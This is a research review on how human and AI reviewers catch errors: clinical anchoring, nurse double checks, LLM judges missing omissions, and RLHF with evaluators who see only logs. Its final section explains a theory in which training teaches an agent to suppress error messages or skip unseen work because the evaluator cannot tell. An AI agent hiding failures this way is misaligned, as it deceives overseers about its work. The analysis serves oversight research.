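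Readings that mentioned the context agreed with the patient's original radiology report 29.4% of the time, compared with 24.9% for the others. Much of this gap came from differences between the images. When Sharma and colleagues compared readers of the same image, the gap shrank to 1.38 percentage points. Readers who mentioned the context did better on 29.4% of these images, worse on 26.7%, and the same on 43.9%. Many of these gains and losses must be due to chance, since two radiologists often disagree about an image anyway.

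The benefit varied by disease. Before adjustment for differences between images, readings that mentioned the context were 16 points more accurate for a collapsed lung, 5.9 points for an enlarged heart and 3.9 points for cloudy areas in the lung. They were 0.8 points less accurate for fluid around the lung, and the other ten categories showed no significant difference. Sharma and colleagues point out that context helped most where the X-ray request often names or strongly implies the diagnosis. For example, a patient who becomes breathless after a chest procedure may well have a collapsed lung.

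This study is weaker evidence about cause than the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, because readers chose whether to mention the context, and some may have used it silently. It also scored readers against a report by a single radiologist, who would normally have known why the patient was there, so a misleading request could have led the reader and the radiologist to the same error. Still, both studies suggest that context helps modestly on average when the main evidence is in the image, and Sharma and colleagues show that the benefit can be large for a particular kind of error even when the average is small.

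### Seeing the AI's answer first

People who see a suggested answer before forming their own often stay close to it, an effect known as *anchoring*. A *judgment-first* protocol is meant to prevent this by making the reviewer record an answer before seeing the AI's.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested such a protocol with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's predictions together with the X-ray. The other eight gave a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the predictions. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. With so few participants, this difference could easily be due to chance.

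The display provides better evidence of anchoring. The AI flagged a finding with a red triangle once its confidence reached 60%, although a finding at 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one at 59%. The table shows how often radiologists reported findings on either side of this threshold.

| AI's confidence | AI-first group | Judgment-first group |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no flag | 20% | 25% |
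| 60–65%, flag | 48% | 40% |

The judgment-first group rarely changed an answer after seeing the flags, so most of its 15-point gap must reflect real differences between the findings. The AI-first group's gap was 28 points, and the flags probably caused the additional 13. Anchoring nearly disappeared for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists looked more carefully.

Anchoring helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, the AI-first group was 96% accurate when the AI was right, compared with 94% for the judgment-first group. When the AI was wrong, the AI-first group was 62% accurate and the judgment-first group 66%. Because the AI was usually right, overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 91% for the AI-first group and 90% for the judgment-first group. The AI alone was 94% accurate.

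The judgment-first group stayed more independent of the AI but also ignored good advice. It revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. The accuracy figures imply that the AI was right in about two thirds of the remaining disagreements. These radiologists also found the AI useful for only 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group. When they reported something that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the AI-first group, although both figures are imprecise. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the protocol did not add time.

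None of the radiologists had the animal's clinical history, so the protocol could protect only their independent judgment of an image that the AI had also analyzed. The protocol might be more useful when the reviewer has information that the AI lacks, because the advice she ignores is then more likely to be wrong.

Other experts have moved much further toward the AI after committing to an answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own assessment, then saw the AI's and moved about halfway toward it on average. They moved further under time pressure. The paper calls this anchoring on the AI, but moving halfway is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the pathologist and makes different mistakes. The larger shift under time pressure is more worrying, because having less time gives a pathologist no new reason to think the AI is right.

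The format of the answer may explain some of the difference between the pathologists and the veterinary radiologists. A person can shift a numerical estimate a little, but can revise a yes-or-no diagnosis only by reversing it. Earlier research is also mixed. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that people often discount advice that is far from their first judgment, yet clinicians have moved toward an algorithm's estimates even when they initially disagreed strongly. Recording a judgment first therefore preserves a reviewer's own view, but doesn't determine how much weight she gives it afterwards.

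A stricter option is never to show the person the AI's answer. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bondi and colleagues on systems that hand difficult cases to people. People can do better when the system tells them it has handed over a case but hides its prediction. This is possible when the person's task is to produce an answer, but a reviewer can't approve a draft without reading it.

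Even an ordinary judgment-first protocol is awkward for drafts, because a doctor who has to write her own reply before she sees the AI's saves no work. A quicker version would ask her to note only the main advice. The doctor who stopped the blood-pressure tablet might write "stopped, check pressure in six weeks", and then both the wrong instruction and the missing appointment would stand out. A colleague who knows only the chart would write "continue as before", and the faulty draft would then look correct. The protocol can help a reviewer remember a fact only if she once knew it. The experiments with X-rays and pathology slides don't show how well this would work for written drafts.

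### Independent and primed double checks of medication

Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Many require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In an *independent* double check, the second nurse works out the drug, dose and patient without hearing what the first found. In a *primed* check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by holding up a syringe and saying "five milligrams, all right?"

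In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses carried out a primed check for 92.5% of them and an independent check for 1.0%, or 36 doses. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

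Where the rules required a double check, doing one was not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a moderate benefit is possible. Nearly all the checks were primed, so the result provides little evidence about independent checks.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the rules did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for these. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check because something seems wrong gets a more thorough one. But nurses who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful in general, and it is hard to separate the two explanations in an observational study.

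Evidence directly comparing independent and primed checks would be more useful, but there is little of it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished the two kinds of check. Of the three good-quality studies, one found fewer errors with double checking, one found no association, and one did not measure the effect on errors. The review found insufficient evidence that two checks are better than one.

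The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organization, agreed that good studies are lacking but drew a different practical conclusion. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* defends using independent checks selectively. Both positions are reasonable. The evidence mostly concerns primed checks, so it gives hospitals little reason to abandon independent checks, but it doesn't show that they work either.

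Getting nurses to do these checks is difficult in practice. Each double check in the study by Westbrook and colleagues took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of 14 publications, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse hindered checking. They recommend saving independent checks for higher-risk situations and giving nurses the staff and time to do them. A clinic that required a second, independent review of every AI draft would probably face the same problems.

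Familiarity with the patient can lead nurses to skip the full check. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, a nurse who had given the same dose for three shifts saw no need to repeat the process: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The dose often is still right, and skipping the check saves time, but a nurse who reasons this way will miss a change made since Wednesday. The doctor who remembers her patient taking a blood-pressure tablet for a decade could make the same mistake.

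An independent double check also misses some prescribing errors, however many staff are available, because both nurses normally work from the same prescription. If the doctor meant to cancel the drug and forgot, both nurses will confirm that the patient should have it, even if their checks are perfectly independent.

### Having a fact, consulting it and weighting it

The doctor who made the phone call knows the fact that would expose the faulty draft, but by the time the draft arrives, she may have dozens of other messages to answer and not think of the call. She then has case knowledge but does not use it. The readers studied by Sharma and colleagues may have done something similar when they did not mention the available context.

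She may also remember the call and still approve the draft. Suppose she is 80% sure that the conversation was with this patient, or odds of 4 to 1. The chart still lists the tablet, which we can suppose is three times as likely if she has confused two patients as if she hasn't. Her confidence should fall to 57%, which is still more than enough reason to ring the patient. But if she counts the AI's draft as further evidence as strong as the chart, her confidence falls to 31%, and she may decide that she has misremembered. The draft came from the chart, so she has counted the chart's mistake twice, much as the radiologists counted one X-ray twice.

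These failures need different remedies. Sending the draft to the right doctor or keeping a better chart gives a reviewer facts she would otherwise lack. Asking for her view before the draft appears may remind her of facts she already knows. To weight those facts correctly, she also needs to know where the AI got its information. A note beside the draft identifying a two-year-old chart entry as the source of the advice would show her that the draft and the chart are a single source.

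A trial of AI drafts could find out which failure is most common by questioning the doctors who approve faulty ones. Before revealing the error, the researchers would ask each doctor whether the patient is still supposed to take the tablet. A doctor who says yes either never knew it had been stopped or has forgotten. If she says no, the researchers could ask whether she thought of this while reading the draft. If she didn't, a prompt might help. If she did, but trusted the chart and the draft over her own memory, she needs to know that the chart and the draft share a source.

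## What machine reviewers miss without the facts of the case

Companies that use AI on a large scale often have a second model review the output of the first, because people can't read it all. Researchers call the reviewing model an *LLM (large language model) judge*.

Model judges also allow a cleaner test of how knowledge affects review than clinicians do. An experimenter can have a model review the same draft twice and change only the documents it receives, whereas a doctor cannot forget what she knows about a patient before a second review. The model keeps whatever it learned in training, but the experimenter can choose cases too recent to be in the training data.

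### Judges with a trusted answer

The simplest thing to give a judge is the correct answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions, such as how a two-year lease on some telephones affects a company's accounts, and a reference answer to each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked the responses right or wrong. Five of the models then judged the responses with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person.

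The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts when choosing which of two responses was correct, as measured by Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Reference given to the judge | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| A person's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

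Without a trusted answer, GPT-4o judged well only on questions it could solve. Its own wrong answers made it a worse judge, a clear case of shared-source error. All five judges did best with a person's answer, and a small model given one could outperform GPT-4o without one.

The experts also had the reference answers when they marked the responses, so some of this agreement could come from the judge and the experts reading the same text. But on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its own answers, once verified by experts, worked nearly as well as human-written references. Kappa was 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, 0.69 with the human-written ones and 0.46 with no reference. When the researchers put a mistake into the reference, kappa fell to 0.21, which was worse than having no reference. Krumdick and colleagues also found that of the 40 GPT-4-written reference answers that came with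 the existing test, 15 were wrong or badly reasoned.

A judge could overrule a reference that looks wrong, and a few did, but this is risky. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with different ones and told judges to follow the reference, but they often followed what they had learned in training instead. That habit might help when the reference answer to a question about a famous person is wrong. It would be harmful if the reference were a note that a patient's doctor had stopped her tablet, because the model could not check this against anything it learned in training.

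How much a reference helps a judge depends partly on the instructions for using it. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested 11 open-source judges and raised their average accuracy from 72.3% to 79.1% by giving them references and instructions for using them. The weaker models gained most. Two other methods that also supplied references reached only 74.0% and 74.8%.

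In most of these tests, the reference makes up for missing expertise more than for missing case knowledge. For example, the right accounting for a lease follows from rules that apply to any company. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) comes closer to reviewing drafts, because it tested judges on summaries of particular articles. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on sound and on faulty output, so guessing scores 0.5. A judge that saw only the summary scored 0.565. Adding the original article raised the score to 0.769, but adding a good summary of it instead gave 0.552.

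Two good summaries can include different information, so a difference between them proves little about the quality of either. On questions with a single correct answer, the reference did help judges, who scored 0.919 with the answer, 0.852 with background information and 0.645 with neither. Replies to patients are more like summaries. Seegmiller and colleagues found that clinicians answer the same message very differently. A colleague's reply would therefore be a poor standard for judging a draft, and the facts about the patient would be more useful.

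### The price of a lookup

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, measured how much a reviewer gains from looking up facts, which takes time. Each draft was a brief that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. The figures came from filings made in July 2026 or later, after the models' training data was collected, so the reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could not have learned them in training. It could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time. For each limit on the number of lookups, Lijo planted a wrong figure in each of 25 drafts.

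| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The scoring nearly guaranteed the zero in the first row, because an error counted as caught only if the reviewer replaced it with the true figure, which it couldn't know without looking it up in the filings. In the second row, the reviewer did twice as well as a single lookup chosen at random, which would have exposed the error only about 15% of the time, so it must have had some idea from the draft where to look. One clue was repetition. When the planted error was another company's figure, the same number appeared twice in the draft, and the reviewer caught 89% of these errors, compared with 44% to 67% of the other kinds.

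The first lookup caught 32% of the errors, and each further one added only 8 or 9 percentage points on average. These figures are rough, with 25 drafts for each number of lookups, but they suggest that one well-chosen lookup helps a busy reviewer a lot and that a reviewer needs all nine to be certain.

Lijo also tested whether the reviewer would look up information when lookups were optional. The prompt counted each lookup as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer followed this arithmetic fairly closely. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of its reviews, and at 10% or more, it checked everything in all of them.

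The reviewer did much worse when the prompt understated the risk. In 40 reviews, the prompt put the share of wrong drafts at 3% when it was really 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of them, and nine briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. Lijo calculates that the misplaced trust saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft and lost 135 minutes later. A warning that the 3% figure was unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer repeated that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

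In these tests of misplaced trust, the reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it. The remaining errors all got through because it had not looked up an available fact, so a better source would not have helped.

This was an easy setting. The reviewer had a list of the nine facts to check and could look up each with one request, and the filings were correct. A doctor reviewing a draft about a blood-pressure tablet has no list of the facts that may have changed, and the error may have come from the chart she would check.

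### Omissions that judges miss with the transcript in hand

Lijo's planted errors were all figures in the draft, so the reviewer always had something to look up. When a draft omits a fact, the reviewer has no text to check. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether LLM judges can find omissions in clinical notes when also given the full consultation transcript.

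The researchers built 500 pairs of notes on simulated medical consultations. Each pair consists of a clean note and a copy with one error. In 298 pairs the copy omits a fact that the transcript establishes, such as an allergy, and in the other 202 it adds or alters something. Public collections of such consultations include notes by clinicians, but an audit of the 98 notes that the researchers wanted to use found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in each, so they corrected the notes before making the pairs.

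Fox and colleagues then tried eight designs of judge, which covered every combination of three choices:

- The judge checks only that the transcript supports the note, or also checks that nothing important is missing.
- It answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10.
- It answers once, or eight times with the answers combined.

The main measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below the same note without the flaw. Ties counted as half, so chance is 0.5. The eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

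Four of the eight designs had no instruction to look for missing information, so their poor results on omissions are hardly surprising. But the four that had it still scored only 0.54 to 0.63. In practice, a judge would also see just one note, without a clean version to compare it with. When two of these designs gave a yes-or-no verdict on single notes, they flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions and 32% of the clean ones. A clinic that used them would waste a lot of time on notes with nothing wrong.

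Access to the facts was therefore not enough, since the transcript contained everything a judge needed to find the missing allergy. Fox and colleagues favor the explanation that a judge can compare a false statement with the transcript but has nothing to start from when a statement is missing. A judge that looks for support for each sentence of the note will never arrive at a fact that appears only in the transcript.

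The same thing happens outside medicine. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted errors in answer keys and had models review the keys. The models found wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. As with the missing legal authorities that Williams described, a reviewer has to redo the author's work to find what is missing.

### Why the usual remedies failed

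Fox and colleagues first tried rewording the instructions for a judge that their own company uses. The judge had been instructed that omissions are not errors. Replacing this with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16% to 26%, with false alarms steady at 12%, but the judge still ranked the pairs correctly only 56% of the time.

Asking the same judge eight times and combining the answers improved its ranking of the omission pairs by about four percentage points on average. Repeated votes can cancel out random slips but not a weakness that affects every vote.

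The researchers also used GEPA, a tool that runs a prompt on examples, has a model study the mistakes, and rewrites the prompt. For the best of the eight designs, the rewritten prompt looked better on the consultations used to select it, but it improved the ranking by less than half a percentage point on consultations that GEPA had not used.

These failures arose partly because the judges had to answer without extended reasoning, as they might in a product where cost and speed matter. When a plain judge could reason at length, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. One design also did better on a model from another family, catching about 20% of omissions with false alarms below 4%. "Omission blindness" is therefore too strong a term for current models at their best. But extra reasoning also made added and altered content easier to detect, so omissions remained much harder to catch.

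### Listing the facts before checking the note

The remedy that worked best was to turn one vague question, whether anything is missing, into many specific ones. Fox and colleagues did this in two ways. The first is a pipeline of separate steps:

1. A model that never sees the note lists the facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by how much they matter.
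3. A judge checks the note for each fact and records whether it is there.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The second is a single prompt that tells the judge to list the facts and then check each one. GEPA had produced this prompt in an early search, but it performed poorly because the judge had no room to write out the list. It worked when the researchers reran it with a large reasoning budget.

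| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | Notes missing a critical fact flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 39.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 58.9% | $0.046 |

For comparison, the best of the eight original designs flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of clean ones. The single prompt finds more omissions for a tenth of the price, but it reports only a score. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, so a doctor can check one line instead of rereading the whole note.

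Access to the list of facts accounted for only about a third of the pipeline's advantage. A plain judge that gave each note one overall score ranked 57% of omission pairs correctly without the list and 63% with it. A version of the pipeline that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 79%. One missing fact among 38 hardly changes an overall impression. On average, clean notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, so a note could omit a critical allergy with little effect on its total.

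Both methods still miss most omissions, and they fail almost completely when a fact missing from one section appears elsewhere in the note. For example, the examination section may no longer record a finding that the doctor's conclusions still refer to. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four (7%), which is about its false-alarm rate. A check for whether the fact appears anywhere in the note will find it. Arguably nothing is missing for someone who reads the whole note, but in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full set, the surviving mention was under a different heading, so someone who read only the section with the omission would not see it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but have not tested this.

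The rates in the table also do not transfer directly to real products. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, false alarms rose to 22% for the pipeline and 44% for the single prompt, partly because real notes leave out many more facts, so a clinic would have to set its own thresholds. Fox and colleagues, who include the physician who checked the pipeline's results, sell evaluation tools. The pipeline also resembles the procedure that produced the test notes, which could inflate its scores, although a cruder fact-listing method with different prompts ranked the pairs about as well.

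### When several judges agree

When an AI reviewer misses errors, adding more AI reviewers may help less than adding people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. For the study, 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers did well. The scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper.

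But the AI reviewers repeated each other. When Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one AI reviewer with each criticism from another, about 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper. For pairs from two human reviewers, about 3% did.

Some of this gap is due to length, because the AI reviews had about four criticisms each and the human reviews about nine. If two reviewers share two points, the overlap is 2 of 16 pairs when each lists four points, but 2 of 81 when each lists nine. But the averages imply that two AI reviews had nearly four matching pairs and two human reviews fewer than three, so the AI reviewers did have less to add to one another, even allowing for length.

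Machine judges that catch the same faults probably also miss the same ones. If three judges all miss the same faulty drafts, their three approvals are no better evidence that a draft is sound than one approval would be.

Giving judges the same reference can also make them agree more often. In the test of 11 open-source judges, average agreement between pairs rose from 76.6% to 81.4% when they had reference answers. This was an improvement because accuracy rose too, but a wrong reference could also have increased agreement.

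Panels can still be useful when their members have the right information. *GPBam* (2026) reports that when three models had the full grading context for German law exams, their pooled marks agreed with the experts' marks more closely than the best single model's did, by as much as 0.15 on a kappa scale. Pooling reduced the effect of individual models' errors, and the context gave all three information they would otherwise have lacked.

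There is also a mathematical limit on how far machine judgments can replace trusted answers. A common approach is to collect a few trusted answers, measure how the judge errs on them, and correct its other judgments accordingly. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of trusted answers needed by more than half. This matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge.

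The scientists also described gaps that more AI reviewers would be unlikely to fill. Their most common complaint, in 54 comments, was that an AI reviewer lacked knowledge of a field's norms. One AI reviewer, for example, criticized a particle-physics paper for not publishing details that researchers at CERN routinely keep internal. In another 37 comments, scientists reported that an AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper.

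### Which results may apply to people

People may not miss omissions more often than factual errors, as the models do. Fox and colleagues point out that physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation caught the two about equally often, roughly a quarter to a third of each. That comparison rests on only four faulty drafts, and the physicians were answering patients' messages, not checking notes against a transcript. The studies of AI scribes do not rule out that doctors also overlook many omissions.

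The findings most likely to apply to people are those that follow from what information the reviewer has. A person who hasn't seen a company's accounts can't correct a plausible wrong figure any more than a model can, and a mistake in an answer key will mislead anyone who trusts it. The model's habit of checking everything or nothing is much less certain to appear in people, because it depended on costs written into the prompt. An understated error rate could well affect people similarly, but Lijo tested only one model.

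It is also unknown whether listing facts first would help a doctor. Writing out 38 facts for every note would take more time than most clinics have, so she would need a short list of the critical ones, perhaps prepared by a model. But a list drawn from an out-of-date chart would repeat the chart's mistakes.

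## What a model learns from reviewers who see only part of its work

A paid rater who approves a faulty answer during training makes the model more likely to give similar answers to everyone, whereas a doctor who approves a faulty draft in a clinic exposes one patient to the error. RLHF trains the model to produce answers that evaluators prefer, so training does not penalize a kind of error they never notice and may even reward it.

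In the example of the thousand drafts, a reader who had only the drafts could have found 20 of the 50 errors and caught 16. Suppose training on her ratings eventually removes all 20. The other 30 remain, because she rated those drafts as good. The model now makes fewer errors, but she catches none of them, and her approval no longer helps distinguish right drafts from wrong ones.

This can happen even if training never adds a hidden error. Training may also add hidden errors if hiding an error is easier than avoiding it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically when RLHF favors hiding errors.

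### What training maximizes

Lang and colleagues describe a task as a sequence of states, s, which covers everything relevant that happens. If an AI agent is installing software, the states include which commands it ran and whether they worked. Each state has a reward, R, which expresses how much the evaluator would value it if she knew about it. The *return* of the whole sequence adds up these rewards:

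G(s) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The evaluator doesn't see s. She sees an observation of it, O(s), such as a log file, and several different sequences can produce the same log. She therefore forms a belief, B(s′ | O(s)), which is the probability she gives to each sequence s′ that might lie behind the log. She then values the log at the average return under that belief:

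G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all possible s′

When she compares two logs, she usually prefers the one she values more, and the larger the difference, the more reliably she does so. With enough comparisons, her choices reveal how much more she values one log than another. Standard RLHF treats these as judgments of what the agent actually did, so it learns G_obs in place of G. Training then looks for the *policy*, π, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes

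J_obs(π) = the average of G_obs(s) over the sequences that π produces

The true objective, J(π), is the same average with G in place of G_obs. J measures how well the agent does, and J_obs measures how well it appears to do.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The *overestimation error* of a sequence is the amount by which its apparent return, G_obs, exceeds its true return, G. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each error is zero when there is no such excess. A policy's overestimation and underestimation errors are the averages of these errors over the sequences it produces.

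Lang and colleagues use these errors to compare a policy with a reference, here the truly best policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also a higher J_obs. The term does not imply that the model intends to deceive. A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but also a lower J. The evaluator then judges the agent's behavior more accurately, but the agent has given up something more valuable to make that possible. They compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

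The main theorem applies when observations are deterministic, meaning the same states always produce the same log. Under the theorem, a policy that maximizes J_obs but is not truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly optimal policy that does not maximize J_obs.

For any policy, J_obs minus J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The policy that training selects appears better than the best policy (higher J_obs) but is actually worse (lower J), so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. A higher overestimation error together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error together with a lower J is overjustification.

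### When hiding an error message pays

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, which adds 1 to its return. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. Success adds another 10, while failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress any error message by adding a few characters to the command. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones, so a hidden failure subtracts a further r. The paper does not fix a value for r. If r is 5, the total return is 11 for success, −4 for a visible failure, −9 for a hidden failure, and 1 for stopping after the drivers.

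After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the drivers installed correctly, as it would if the agent had stopped there. Suppose the evaluator values stopping there at 1 and a hidden failure at −9, and thinks there is a 20% chance that such a log hides a failure. She then values the log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1, compared with −4 for a log with a visible failure. Hiding the failure therefore raises her estimate of the result by 3, even though it lowers the result's actual value by 5.

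Hiding a failure increases a policy's apparent return if the evaluator's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 50% here. The table gives the average true return of each policy, with the apparent return in parentheses. Training selects the policy with the highest apparent return.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Evaluator's suspicion | Stop after the drivers | Try CUDA, show errors | Try CUDA, hide errors |
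|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 1 (−1) | 3.5 (3.5) | 1 (5) |
| 50% | 70% | 1 (−6) | 3.5 (3.5) | 1 (2.5) |
| 10% | 20% | 1 (−1) | −2.5 (−2.5) | −7 (0.2) |
| 10% | 70% | 1 (−6) | −2.5 (−2.5) | −7 (−4.3) |

When CUDA has an even chance of installing, a trusting evaluator teaches the agent to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation, while a suspicious evaluator teaches it the right behavior. When CUDA will probably fail, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but neither evaluator teaches it to. The trusting evaluator teaches it to try CUDA anyway and hide the failures. Because an agent that simply stops looks as if it might be hiding something, the suspicious evaluator teaches it to try CUDA and show the failures, which is called overjustification.

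If the chance of success is above zero but below one third, training won't produce the right policy, however suspicious the reviewer is. An agent that tries CUDA and hides its errors will sometimes succeed, which looks excellent to the reviewer, and when it fails it produces the same log as an agent that stopped.

An agent can also learn to skip work because its evaluator trusts it. In another of the paper's examples, an agent has installed the programming language Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried. Stopping after Python is worth 1, a silent success 6 and a failure 0. An attempt has an even chance of succeeding, so it is worth 3 on average and the agent should try. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means success values the silent log at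 5.5. The agent can get that log every time by stopping after Python, so it learns not to install NumPy.

If the reviewer is only 10% sure, the agent learns to print a long report of each success. If reading the report carries a penalty of 1, the average return is 2.5. She loses less here by being too suspicious than by being too trusting, but neither leads to the best policy.

### Correcting for what the evaluator can see

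Standard RLHF goes wrong in these examples partly because it treats a judgment of the log as a judgment of the work. If the designers knew the evaluator's belief, they could look for a return function that would lead someone with that belief to make the same choices. Lang and colleagues prove that her choices then determine the true return function except for a harmless constant and a remainder they call the *ambiguity*. The ambiguity consists of every change to the return function that some set of rewards could produce without changing her valuation of any log. It is written ker B ∩ im Γ, where B turns returns into the evaluator's valuations of logs and Γ turns rewards into returns.

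In the NumPy example, the ambiguity is zero. The evaluator's reactions to other logs show that installing Python and stopping is worth 1. If she values the silent log at 1.5, and the designers know she assigns a 10% probability to a silent success, then a silent success must be worth 6, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5.

In the CUDA example, however, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely and values the log at 11. The true return is 11 in both cases, but returns of 1 without suppression and 21 with it also average 11, so they would fit her choices equally well. A system that inferred the second pair would train the agent to suppress errors every time. More comparisons of logs would not help, because they all depend on the same average. The designers would need another kind of evidence,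 such as ratings from someone who can also see the commands.

Lang and colleagues tested this correction on a simulated evaluator in four versions of the examples. Standard RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four, and the corrected method found the best policy in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the ambiguity in that version could have led to a different result. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small mistake about the evaluator's belief causes only a small mistake in the inferred returns. When there is ambiguity, the correction can do worse than standard RLHF, and they construct a case where some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies.

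In practice, nobody can write down an evaluator's probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with beliefs about a list of features, such as "CUDA works" or "the agent hid an error". Their example is an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed the hand was holding it. A training system that modeled this belief could credit their approval to grasping the ball rather than to placing the hand in front of it.

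The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across observations to separate the features. If, after reading any log, she is always as confident that CUDA works as she is that the agent hid nothing, her feedback can't show how much she values each. The designers don't need her exact list of features, as long as theirs can represent every return function and pattern of feedback that hers allows. A longer list is therefore safer, but separating all its features is harder. Lang and Forré suggest building such lists from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this.

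### What the theorem depends on

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for how evaluators choose is unrealistic, since people don't calculate expected returns. The correction for the evaluator's belief relies on that formula, but the theorem about deceptive inflation and overjustification holds for any way of assigning apparent values to the agent's behavior, as long as training maximizes those values.

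A stronger assumption is that training finds the policy with the highest apparent value. A real model may never try suppressing an error message, in which case training cannot reward it for doing so. The theorem also sets no minimum for the harm, so a policy slightly worse than the best one counts as harmful even if nobody would care about the difference.

The evaluator's belief also stays fixed while the agent changes. If the agent always tries CUDA and hides its errors, every log that shows only the drivers comes from a hidden failure. An evaluator who knew this would value that log at −9, and the agent would no longer benefit from hiding errors. Lang and colleagues show more generally that apparent and true performance would be equal if the evaluator knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly. In practice, she could learn about the hidden failures by checking whether CUDA runs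 on a sample of the machines, but not from the logs alone.

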